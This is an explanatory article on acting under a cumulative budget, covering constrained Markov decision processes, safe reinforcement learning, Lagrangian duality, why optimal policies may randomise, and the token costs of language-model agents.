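# Acting under a cumulative budget: constrained decision processes, safe reinforcement learning, and agents that forecast their own resource needs

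## What does it mean to act under a cumulative budget?

An agent acts under a cumulative budget when a limit applies to the total it uses or risks over a whole run of a task. The limit may be on money, battery charge, computing time or damage. A delivery robot can have a correct route to every address on its list and still run out of battery two streets from the last one. A coding program can use up its allowance when it is one edit away from a working repair. Both are able to do the task, but they must choose each step with the total in mind while it is still uncertain how much later steps will add.

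The standard model for acting under a cumulative budget is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which an agent maximises reward while keeping its cumulative cost under a limit. Safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents under safety requirements, largely uses the same idea. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the field's prevalent approach as maximising expected cumulative reward subject to safety constraints.

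### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step choice under uncertainty. At each step the agent observes a *state*, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, and picks an *action*. The state and action together determine the *reward*, a number that measures how well the step served the task, and the probability of each possible next state. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemical process whose state is a temperature and a concentration. If the controller chooses a high flow of coolant, the temperature falls one level with probability 0.9 and stays the same with probability 0.1.

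A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the odds of each action, for each state. Unlike a fixed list of actions, it covers whichever state arises. The *horizon* is the number of steps in a run. *Discounting* multiplies the amount at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1, so that later amounts count for less and an endless sum stays finite. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods by which an agent finds a good policy by trying actions and observing what follows, without being given the odds of each outcome in advance.

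A constrained MDP adds a second number to every step, the *cost*, and keeps it separate from the reward. With a horizon of $H$ steps and a budget $B$, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le B .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the runs that the policy would produce. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use this form, with a finite horizon and no discounting. When there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit, as in the definition in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). A robot might have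 one limit on energy use and another on collisions. A policy that meets all the limits is *feasible*. If no policy is feasible, the problem has no solution, as when every route needs more charge than the battery holds.

A small example shows most of the difficulty. Suppose an agent makes exactly one attempt at a task in each run. A basic attempt uses 1 unit of a resource and succeeds with probability 0.4. A thorough attempt uses 3 units and succeeds with probability 0.8. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns nothing, so the expected reward is the probability of success. The budget is 2 units. Without a budget, the agent would always make the thorough attempt, but that would exceed the budget by 1 unit. If it always makes the basic attempt, it succeeds in 40% of runs and leaves half the budget unused. Whether it can use the other half depends on whether the budget applies to the average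 over many runs, as in the formula above, or to each run separately.

The model comes from operations research. Kallenberg's *Derman's book as inspiration* (2013) recounts that in 1960 D'Epenoux, De Ghellinck and Manne published ways of solving MDPs by linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear limits. In 1962 Cyrus Derman's *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* used the same method to derive optimal rules for several control problems. A limit on a further cost can be added to the linear programme as another constraint, and Derman gave a chapter of a 1970 book to problems of this kind. Kallenberg treats that chapter as the starting point for the study of constrained MDPs, and gives inventory management as a natural example, in which a firm minimises its total costs while keeping shortages below a given number. Early solutions assumed that under any fixed rule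 the process settles into a single group of recurring states. A 1972 note, *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, removed that restriction for long-run average costs. In 1984 Arie Hordijk and Kallenberg showed that in the general case the best policy may have to change with time. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) set out a unified theory, with examples such as a controller that must balance delay, loss and throughput in a queue. Papers on safe reinforcement learning still cite it for the definition of a constrained MDP.

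### What a limit on the sum does

Machine-learning researchers have used the model for budgeted decision-making and, more recently, for safety-critical applications, according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The same mathematics applies to both because it needs only a number for each step and a limit on the sum of those numbers. Tetteh and Fleming's simulated walking and running robots incur a cost of 1 on each step in which they exceed a speed threshold, with a budget of 25 over a run of up to 1,000 steps. The cost could instead count units of battery charge without changing the form of the problem.

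The shared form assumes that costs add up. This is true of money, but for harm it is a modelling choice. If every step above a speed threshold has a cost of 1, for example, a slight excess counts the same as a large one. The formula also leaves out what happens once the budget is used up. An empty battery ends the run, while a robot that has used up its allowance of safety violations can keep committing them until somebody stops it.

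A ban applies to single steps, while a cumulative limit applies to their total over a run. A designer can impose a ban by removing an action from the list available in a given state, which leaves an ordinary MDP. Under a cumulative limit, no single speeding step in Tetteh and Fleming's tasks is forbidden, but the number of them is limited. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) ranks the expected cumulative constraint as weaker than a safety condition that must hold at every time step. Bloor and colleagues go further and consider limits that hold only in expectation insufficient for most engineering systems. Even so, the planner has more to consider under a cumulative limit than under a ban, because whether a step is acceptable depends on the rest of the run.

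A budget limits total cost, whereas a penalty in the reward subtracts $\lambda$ for each unit of cost and lets the agent maximise $r-\lambda c$ with no limit. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 per unit gives the cheap attempt a score of $0.4-0.1=0.3$ and the thorough one $0.8-0.3=0.5$, so the agent always makes the thorough attempt and spends 3. At a penalty of 0.3, the scores are 0.1 and −0.1, so the agent always makes the cheap attempt and spends 1. Neither penalty produces spending of 2. The preference flips at 0.2, where the two attempts score the same and maximising the score does not determine which to choose. A designer who wants a particular level of spending has to search for a new penalty whenever the costs or the odds of success change. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a mathematical blog post, shows that even with the best possible $\lambda$, maximising the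 penalised reward can yield a policy that fails the original problem.

### The cost still to come

To judge a step by the rest of the run, an agent needs the *cost-to-go*: the expected cost from the present situation onward if it follows a given policy. Write $V_c^{\pi}(s,t)$ for the cost-to-go from state $s$ at step $t$. It obeys a one-step recursion,

$$V_c^{\pi}(s,t)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_c^{\pi}(s',t+1)\Big],\qquad V_c^{\pi}(s,H)=0 ,$$

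where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the chance that the policy picks action $a$ and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ follows. In words, the cost still to come is the cost of this step plus the average cost still to come from wherever the step leads. At the end of the run nothing remains to pay, so one can start there and work backwards. In an environment without chance the averaging over next states drops out: as *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) notes for the discounted version, the cost-to-go of an action is then its own cost plus the discounted cost-to-go of the one state that follows.

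Suppose a robot uses 2 units of charge to reach a door. With probability 0.75 the door is open and the job is done. Otherwise the robot must take a detour that uses 8 more units. The cost-to-go is $2+0.25\times 8=4$, so with 5 units left, this policy fits the remaining budget on average, although one run in four will need 10. The cost-to-go depends on the policy as well as the robot's position. A robot that gives up at a closed door has a cost-to-go of 2 from the same spot. At the start of a run, the cost-to-go averaged over possible starting states is the quantity that the CMDP keeps below $B$.

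Many learning algorithms work with a discounted version of this quantity, in which the factor $\gamma$ multiplies the second term in the brackets. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, defines both reward and cost as discounted sums over an infinite horizon. Discounting keeps these sums finite and makes the recursion converge when a learner applies it repeatedly. But a limit on the discounted cost does not necessarily limit the total cost. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and a policy incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.25 at each step. Its expected discounted cost is $0.25/(1-0.99)=25$, which meets a limit of 25, but its expected undiscounted cost over 1,000 steps is 250, ten times the limit. The gap can be larger when costs come late, because later costs are discounted more heavily. A single cost of 1,000 at step 500 adds less than 7 to the discounted sum.

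If costs are non-negative and the horizon $H$ is finite, the discounted total does bound the true total. Every step has a weight of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$, so the true total is at most $\gamma^{-(H-1)}$ times the discounted one. For $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 steps, that factor is about 23,000, so the bound is too loose to be of much use. The mismatch also occurs in practice. The implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested train their value functions (learned estimates of future reward and cost) on discounted targets, while the evaluation adds up undiscounted totals.

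The discounted limit is exactly right if the discount factor describes a random end to the process, an interpretation that Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) recall in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*. If a run has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending after every step, whatever the agent does, its expected undiscounted cost equals the discounted sum. At $\gamma=0.99$, such runs last 100 steps on average. Limits set by a battery or an invoice seldom work this way. Piunovskiy and Zhang's own constrained problem uses undiscounted totals, and each run can end in a state where no further costs arise, which is closer to a task that ends when it is completed.

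### Language-model agents and their bills

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each a short word or a piece of one, and providers charge by the token. A language-model agent is a program that calls such a model repeatedly and lets it act through tools, such as commands that open files, run tests or search the web. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repair software. In each round, the model writes a response, the program carries out the tool call in it, and the model receives the full, unchanged history in the next round. Users pay for the tokens even when the task fails.

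The model's *context* is the text it can refer to during a call. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, this includes standing instructions, all earlier messages, tool results and tool definitions. The model processes the whole context again on each call, and the provider bills for it again. OpenAI charges for all previous input tokens in a chain of responses even when the developer passes only a reference to the earlier response.

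Because each call rereads the accumulated context, total input grows quickly. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context, adds 2,000 in every round and makes 50 calls. The last call reads 108,000 tokens, but the 50 calls together read 2.95 million. With steady additions, this growth is quadratic, though Bai and colleagues describe it as exponential. They measured about 1,200 times as many tokens in agentic coding tasks as in a multi-turn conversation about code. The context window, up to a million tokens on Anthropic's current models, limits the size of each call, while a token budget limits the total across all calls, so an agent can exceed its budget even if every call is well within the window.

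Providers reduce the cost of this repetition by caching, or storing the results of processing text so they can be reused. On most of its models, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write text to a five-minute cache and a tenth of the normal price to read it back. Caching lowers the price of repeated tokens but not their number, so an agent can exhaust a token budget and a dollar budget at quite different times. Bai and colleagues found that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-reading cached context used the most tokens and cost the most money in every phase of the work. By contrast, Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran another model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times and found that output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, with 96.3% of input coming from the cache. Smékal attributes such splits to the price schedule and the cache rate as well as to the agent,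 and both results would need to be recalculated for other models.

A language model agent fits the constrained MDP fairly naturally. The state is the context together with the files and programs the agent is working on, an action is the model's next response with its tool call, the cost is what the provider bills for that call, and the reward is a solved task. The full cost of an action can differ from its immediate price by much more than in the robot's case. An agent that opens a 5,000-token file with 40 calls still to make adds 200,000 input tokens to the run. If the file is read from the cache on every later call, the charge is equivalent to roughly 26,000 uncached tokens, still five times the length of the file. With only two calls left, the same file adds 10,000 tokens. Whether the file is worth opening therefore depends on how many calls remain, which the agent has to forecast.

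## How is the best policy found when the environment is known, and why may it randomise?

A planner that knows the probability of every outcome can compute the best policy under an expected-cost limit without trying any actions. The standard method is linear programming, which operations researchers brought to these problems in the early 1960s. It works because the planner searches over how often the agent will take each action in each state, rather than over policies.

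### Visit frequencies instead of policies

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often, in expectation, the agent visits each pair of state and action. With a finite horizon it has one entry for each state, action and step,

$$q_t(s,a)=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

which is the form that Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, use. To get the expected reward of a run, one multiplies each entry by the reward for that state and action and adds everything up. The expected cost works the same way. Both sums are linear in $q$. Neither is linear in the policy itself, because a change in the odds at an early step also changes how likely the agent is to reach each later state.

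Some tables of numbers do not correspond to any policy. An agent cannot act in a state more often than it arrives there, and the planner has to write this into the problem. If $\mu(s)$ is the chance that a run starts in state $s$, the full linear programme is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{q\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{t,s,a} q_t(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a q_0(s,a)=\mu(s) && \text{for every } s,\\
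& \sum_a q_t(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,q_{t-1}(s',a') && \text{for every } s \text{ and } t\ge 1,\\
& \sum_{t,s,a} q_t(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le B .
\end{aligned}$$

The two equations are the *flow balance*: the chance of acting in a state at step $t$ equals the chance of having arrived there. The last line is the budget, and each further kind of cost adds one more line like it. Once the planner has a solution, it reads off the policy by dividing,

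$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\frac{q_t(s,a)}{\sum_b q_t(s,b)} .$$

If the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches that state at that step and any action will do.

The robot from the previous section uses 2 units of charge to reach a door that is open with probability 0.75. Suppose that at a closed door it can either make the detour, for 8 more units, or give up, and that its expected cost may be at most 3. Let $x$ be the probability that the door is closed and the robot makes the detour. By flow balance, the probability that it gives up is $0.25-x$. The expected cost is $2+8x$, so the limit requires $x\le 0.125$, and the probability of success, $0.75+x$, is highest at $x=0.125$. The door is closed with probability 0.25, so the best policy is to make the detour with probability $0.125/0.25=0.5$ when the door is closed.

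One might expect a policy that remembers the whole run to do better than one that looks only at the current state. Under an expected-cost limit it does not. In the post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári proves for the discounted case that whatever a policy remembers, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure. Since reward and cost depend on nothing else, the two policies are equally good. (With a finite horizon, the memoryless policy also needs to know the step number.)

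The programme has one unknown for each combination of state, action and step, so it suits small problems. Efroni and colleagues expect it to require too much computation when the state space is large. A language-model agent's state includes thousands of tokens of text, so there are too many possible states to list. For such agents, the programme is more useful for understanding the best policy than for computing it.

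### Why the best policy may randomise

The example with two attempts has one state and one step, so the programme has two unknowns, the probability $q_1$ of a basic attempt and the probability $q_2$ of a thorough one. The planner maximises $0.4q_1+0.8q_2$ subject to $q_1+q_2=1$ and $q_1+3q_2\le 2$. The solution is $q_1=q_2=0.5$, which succeeds with probability 0.6 at an expected cost of 2. A *deterministic* policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state at the same step, can only make the basic attempt, because the thorough one costs 3, so it succeeds with probability 0.4. Randomising lets the agent use the half of the budget that the basic attempt leaves unused, but half of its runs then cost more than 2.

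Without a cost limit, randomising never helps, because the agent could always take the better of the mixed actions instead. The occupancy measures form a many-sided solid whose corners are the deterministic policies, and a linear objective always has a maximum at a corner. A cost limit cuts through this solid and creates new corners where the cut crosses its edges. Each new corner is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the ends of its edge, so the best policy may need to randomise.

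The same geometry shows how much randomness the agent needs. At a corner of a linear programme, the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of constraints, not counting the non-negativity conditions. Here there is one flow equation for each state-step pair that the agent reaches, plus one constraint for each cost limit. Each of these pairs needs at least one action, so $K$ cost limits allow at most $K$ extra actions in total. Some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most $K$ state-step pairs, and with a single budget, in at most one. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), by Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz, proves the corresponding result for discounted problems with a countable number of states.

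A policy that randomises in only one state may still toss a coin many times, because the agent tosses again on every visit to that state. Feinberg and Shwartz show that there are other optimal policies that randomise at most $K$ times in any run, where $K$ is the number of constraints. The agent can also do all its randomising before it starts. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, a mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies is enough when costs are undiscounted and non-negative. For example, the robot could toss its coin at the charging station and follow either "detour if the door is closed", with an expected cost of 4, or "give up if it is closed", with a cost of 2. The average is 3, as before.

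Engineers may have good reasons to avoid randomised policies. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers help only with reproducibility. However, Szepesvári shows that refusing to randomise can, in the worst case, lose as much as the gap between the best policy and the worst. The best deterministic policy is also computationally hard to find.

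### The value of one more unit of budget

The planner can also move the cost limit into the objective, with a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ as the price of a unit of cost. Write $V_r^{\pi}$ and $V_c^{\pi}$ for the expected total reward and cost of a policy. The *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^{\pi}-\lambda\,(V_c^{\pi}-B)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]+\lambda B .$$

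For a fixed $\lambda\ge 0$, the last term is constant and the rest is an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, which the planner can solve by working backwards from the final step. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L(\pi,\lambda)$ over all policies. A policy that meets the limit has $V_c^{\pi}-B\le 0$, so its reward is at most $L(\pi,\lambda)$ and therefore at most $D(\lambda)$. Each $\lambda$ thus gives an upper bound on the reward the constrained agent can achieve. The *dual problem* is to find the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound.

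For the two attempts,

$$D(\lambda)=\max(0.4-\lambda,\ 0.8-3\lambda)+2\lambda=\max(0.4+\lambda,\ 0.8-\lambda),$$

which is lowest at $\lambda=0.2$, where it equals 0.6. This is exactly the success rate of the best mixture. The agreement is an instance of *strong duality*: the lowest bound equals the best achievable reward. Efroni and colleagues take the result for constrained MDPs from Altman's book. It follows from the linear programme, since a linear programme with a finite optimum always has the same value as its dual.

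The optimal multiplier is also the rate at which extra budget raises the best achievable reward. With a budget between 1 and 3, the agent makes the thorough attempt with probability $(B-1)/2$ and succeeds with probability $0.4+0.2(B-1)$, so each extra unit adds 0.2 to the success rate. Above 3, the agent can always make the thorough attempt, so more budget adds nothing and the multiplier is zero. Below 1, it cannot make even the basic attempt every time, and if no option uses less budget, the problem has no solution. In general, the best achievable reward rises with the budget in straight segments, each no steeper than the one before, because the planner first uses budget where a unit adds the most reward. The multiplier may be more informative than the policy to someone setting the budget, because they can compare it directly with the cost of supplying another unit.

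The two attempts tie at this best price, as the previous section noted. Every mixture of them therefore scores the same, so knowing the correct price is not enough to find the correct policy.

Such a tie does not always occur. If there is also a medium attempt that costs 2 and succeeds with probability 0.7, it is the best policy within the budget, and it alone scores highest at any price strictly between 0.1 and 0.3. But if the medium attempt succeeds with probability 0.55, it does not score highest at any price, because the basic attempt beats it at prices above 0.15 and the thorough attempt beats it at prices below 0.25. A designer who rules out randomising would still want the medium attempt, since it is the best single option within the budget, but could not find it by adjusting the price.

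### Can a single reward replace the limit?

This tie is central to a dispute about the foundations of reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. If so, we should be able to express "do well within this budget" as a reward, but Szepesvári's 2020 post argues that this is not possible in general.

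The argument extends to any reward on the states and actions, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy among its best ones. If every deterministic policy is worse than the best mixture in the constrained problem, no such reward is maximised by exactly the right policies. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier merges the objectives the "scalarisation fallacy", and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays the three moves with equal odds, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the equal mixture is safe if the opponent then adapts. In the constrained problem, the multiplier corresponds to the opponent. When it is 0.2, an agent that always makes the thorough attempt does as well as the mixture, but its overspending would then raise the multiplier.

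Someone who knows the budget can break the tie by hand, choosing the mixture that spends exactly 2. That choice uses the limit a second time, as information missing from the reward.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example much closer to an everyday task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third place, which it must cross to get between them. It cannot stay in this connecting place for two steps in a row. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal odds at every step, and so spends a third of its time in each place. If the designer rewards all three places equally, every policy scores the same. Under any other weights, some other policy scores strictly higher than this one.

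Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier, the penalty per unit spent, while the agent works. Suppose an agent repeats the two-attempt task, raising the multiplier by 0.1 for each unit it spends above 2 and lowering it by 0.1 for each unit below. When the multiplier is 0.15, the agent makes a thorough attempt, spends 3 and raises the multiplier to 0.25. It then makes a basic attempt, spends 1 and lowers the multiplier back to 0.15. By alternating between the two, the agent spends 2 on average and succeeds 60% of the time without randomising. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version for long-run averages. Under their assumptions, the run satisfies every requirement with probability one, and the reward falls short of the best by an amount that shrinks with the size of the multiplier's steps. The agent must never stop adjusting the multiplier, because the policy in use at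 any moment may be far from optimal. The result does not contradict Szepesvári, whose claim concerns MDPs with the original states and actions, because here the multiplier has become part of the state.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct reply on the reward hypothesis itself. It treats a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions. It proves that a reward depending only on the latest step, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility: the preference ranks any two options, contains no cycles, and satisfies *independence* and *continuity*. The fifth limits how the preference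 between two futures may change when the same step comes before both.

Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that constrained objectives can violate independence and continuity. The choice between the two attempts also violates independence, which requires that an agent that prefers A to B still prefers A after both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Under the budget of 2, the agent prefers the basic attempt to the thorough one because the thorough one exceeds the limit. If each is mixed half and half with the basic attempt, the first mixture is still the basic attempt, with success 0.4, while the second is the optimal coin toss, with success 0.6. The agent now prefers the second, so its preference has reversed. Independence implies that a mixture can never be strictly better than everything in it, so any problem in which the agent must randomise violates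 the axiom.

The agent's preferences violate continuity. It ranks the coin toss above the basic attempt and the basic attempt above the thorough one, so continuity requires some blend of the coin toss and the thorough attempt to be exactly as good as the basic attempt. No such blend exists, because the coin toss already uses the full 2 units on average. Adding any chance of a thorough attempt, however small, makes the blend exceed the limit and rank below the basic attempt.

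Bowling and colleagues accept Szepesvári's result and conclude that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. The disagreement is over whether a goal that violates the axioms still counts as a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the same theorem as a reason for caution about the hypothesis, because rewards can then encode only goals that involve no incomparable or incommensurable values. A plausible example of an excluded goal is a limit on injuries that no amount of extra productivity can offset.

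*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, points out that the hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is taken to be carrying out one particular deterministic policy. The reward can then be 1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for each that does not. This does not help in the budgeted case, because the policy to be matched may be a mixture, and because the designer would have to solve the constrained problem before writing down the reward. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) instead adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises runs that exceed the limit.

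Whether a designer can replace the budget limit with a price depends on whether unspent budget has a use. If a company can spend a saved dollar elsewhere, a price per dollar describes what it wants, and the tie at 0.2 is harmless because the company is indifferent. If the limit is an external threshold, such as a legal cap on average emissions, a price is only a tool for finding the policy, and the limit has to stay in the problem. Szepesvári thinks the hypothesis is too narrow for such cases, but still recommends studying single-reward methods first, because algorithms that learn the price alongside the policy build on them.

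### Replanning midway

In an ordinary MDP, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the plan reaches. This is *Bellman's principle of optimality*, and it lets a planner work backwards one step at a time. The principle can fail when there is a limit on expected cost, as Moshe Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996).

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe Haviv's example. With probability 0.5, a process moves from the start into a region that it never leaves, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a junction, where the agent makes its only decision. Action $a$ leads to a region that pays \$10 per step, and action $b$ leads to one that pays \$20 per step but where the process spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time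 in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. Calculated from the start, the share under $b$ is $0.5\times(0.2+0.1)=0.15$, which is over the limit, so the agent has to plan on $a$. But an agent that started at the junction would choose $b$, because it pays twice as much and its 10% share is within the limit.

An agent that reaches the junction and solves the problem again with the original limit will therefore abandon its plan. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. If the agent always replans this way, the average over all runs from the start is 15%, which breaks the limit even though each calculation satisfied it.

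Chong and colleagues show that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit is adjusted as the plan proceeds. The unlucky half of the runs uses $0.5\times 0.2=0.1$ of the allowed 0.125. This leaves 0.025 for the half that reaches the junction, so the limit there is $0.025/0.5=0.05$, and under that limit $a$ is the right choice. They also prove that the same multiplier remains valid in every state that the plan can reach. An agent can thus replan consistently by carrying forward either the adjusted limit or the multiplier, although the multiplier again does not determine how to break ties.

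The adjusted limit is generally not the budget minus what the agent has spent so far. When the robot finds the door closed, it has used 2 of its 3 units. If it replans with an expected-cost limit of 1, it will make the 8-unit detour with probability 1/8 instead of 1/2. Its overall chance of success drops from 0.875 to about 0.78, and its average spending drops from 3 units to 2.25, leaving part of the budget unused. The original plan allowed an average of 4 further units at a closed door because runs that find the door open spend nothing more, which leaves more for the others. This makes sense for a fleet of robots with a shared energy bill, but not for a single robot with 1 unit left in its battery, which can't use energy saved in other runs.

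Haviv objected to the limit itself. At the junction, the agent knows it has escaped the bad region, yet the time it might have spent there still affects what it is allowed to do. Chong and colleagues show the opposite distortion with a lottery. A person wants the expected share of time spent broke to stay below 30%, and would be broke 20% of the time after behaving prudently and not winning. If the chance of winning is one in a hundred, the limit after a win is 1,020% of the time, so it has no effect. The optimal plan is to squander the prize, because a win is so rare that what follows it hardly changes the average.

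Haviv recommended limits that every run must satisfy, which do not have this defect. In Haviv's example, however, no policy can meet such a limit, because half of the runs enter the bad region and exceed 12.5% whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. If each region that the agent can choose at the junction has a separate 12.5% limit, $b$ is the best action both before and after the process reaches the junction. This seems sensible where a designer can separate bad luck from bad decisions, but it no longer guarantees that the overall average stays within the limit, which may be what a regulator or finance department wanted.

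### Starting from somewhere else

The same dependence on other runs means that the best policy depends on where runs begin. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is optimal from every starting state. Szepesvári's post gives a two-state example where this fails under a constraint. Runs that start on the right earn credit towards the constraint, while runs that start on the left can gain reward only by using up that credit. If half the runs start on the left, the agent there should always take the rewarding action. If three quarters do, it should take that action with probability 1/3, and if all do, it should never take it.

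Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, ask how much the best achievable reward can change when the mix of starting states does. Their most useful bound comes from the dual problem. Suppose the planner has solved the problem for one mix $\mu_0$ and found the price $\lambda_0$. Let $W_0(s)$ be the highest expected total of $r-\lambda_0 c$ from state $s$. Then for any other mix $\mu_1$,

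$$V^*(\mu_1)\ \le\ \sum_s \mu_1(s)\,W_0(s)+\lambda_0 B ,$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable reward. The bound holds because every price gives an upper bound, including one that the planner computed for different circumstances. It needs no new optimisation, only a weighted average.

On 100 randomly generated problems with 100 states and two constraints, the median gap between the bound and the true value was about 0.3% even for the starting mixes furthest from the original, compared with 9% and 61% for two alternative bounds. The bound may be tighter on random problems than on real ones, but the gap was even smaller on a simulated pendulum with 2,500 states, which had to balance upright under limits on energy and on time under water.

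A policy can also do badly from starting states that its designer did not plan for. For the pendulum, Tercan and Ozay computed one policy for runs that mostly begin near the upright position and tested it on 100 random mixes of starting states. It stayed within the limits and came within 0.01 of the best achievable reward on only 33 of them, while a policy computed for evenly spread starting states did so on 51. The first policy broke the energy limit under most other mixes. A pendulum that starts upright needs very little force, so the policy could waste energy in positions it would rarely reach and still meet the limit. When more runs began in those positions, the waste put it over the limit.

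A designer can check for this problem before deployment. A fixed policy's expected cost under a new mix of starting states is the average of its cost-to-go over that mix, so the designer only needs to compute the cost-to-go once to find which mixes would break the limit.

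## Does the limit hold on average or in every run?

A limit on expected cost lets some runs go over budget as long as others stay under it. In the example with two attempts, the best policy goes over budget in half its runs. Other limits restrict how often runs go over budget, how much the worst runs use on average, or how much any single run may use.

### Five limits on the same total

Write $C=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}c(s_t,a_t)$ for the total cost of a run. The limits are

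$$\begin{aligned}
\text{expected cost:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]\le B\\
\text{chance constraint:}\quad & \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(C>B)\le\delta\\
\text{conditional value at risk:}\quad & \mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C)\le B\\
\text{almost sure:}\quad & \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(C\le B)=1\\
\text{anytime:}\quad & \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k}c(s_t,a_t)\le B\ \text{ for every } k<H\Big)=1 .
\end{aligned}$$

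A chance constraint lets at most a share $\delta$ of runs exceed the budget. An almost-sure limit lets none exceed it, but applies only to the final total. An anytime limit applies to the running total after every step. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) was the first formal study of anytime limits.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean cost of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of runs. (Some papers write the remaining share, $1-\varepsilon$, in the subscript.) If many runs have the same cost, the worst share may include only some of them. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give an example with six equally likely losses. The worst 5/12 consists of the two largest losses and half of the third largest, so their weights in the mean are 2/5,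 2/5 and 1/5. The related *value at risk* is the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on value at risk.

In the example, the basic attempt costs 1 and the thorough one costs 3. If the agent makes the thorough attempt with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $0.4+0.4p$ at an expected cost of $1+2p$. An expected-cost limit of 2 therefore allows $p=0.5$, as before.

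Now limit the mean of the worst half of runs to 2. As long as $p\le 0.5$, the worst half contains all the thorough attempts, and basic attempts make up the remaining $0.5-p$. Its mean is

$$\frac{3p+1\times(0.5-p)}{0.5}=1+4p ,$$

which is at most 2 when $p\le 0.25$. A chance constraint is simpler, because a run exceeds the budget exactly when the agent makes the thorough attempt. If at most 10% of runs may do so, $p=0.1$. An almost-sure limit requires $p=0$, and so does an anytime limit, since a run has only one step.

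| Limit, with a budget of 2 | Probability of the thorough attempt | Success rate | Runs over budget | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.5 | 0.60 | 50% | 2.0 |
| CVaR of the worst half | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Chance constraint of 10% | 0.1 | 0.44 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Almost sure or anytime | 0 | 0.40 | 0% | 1.0 |

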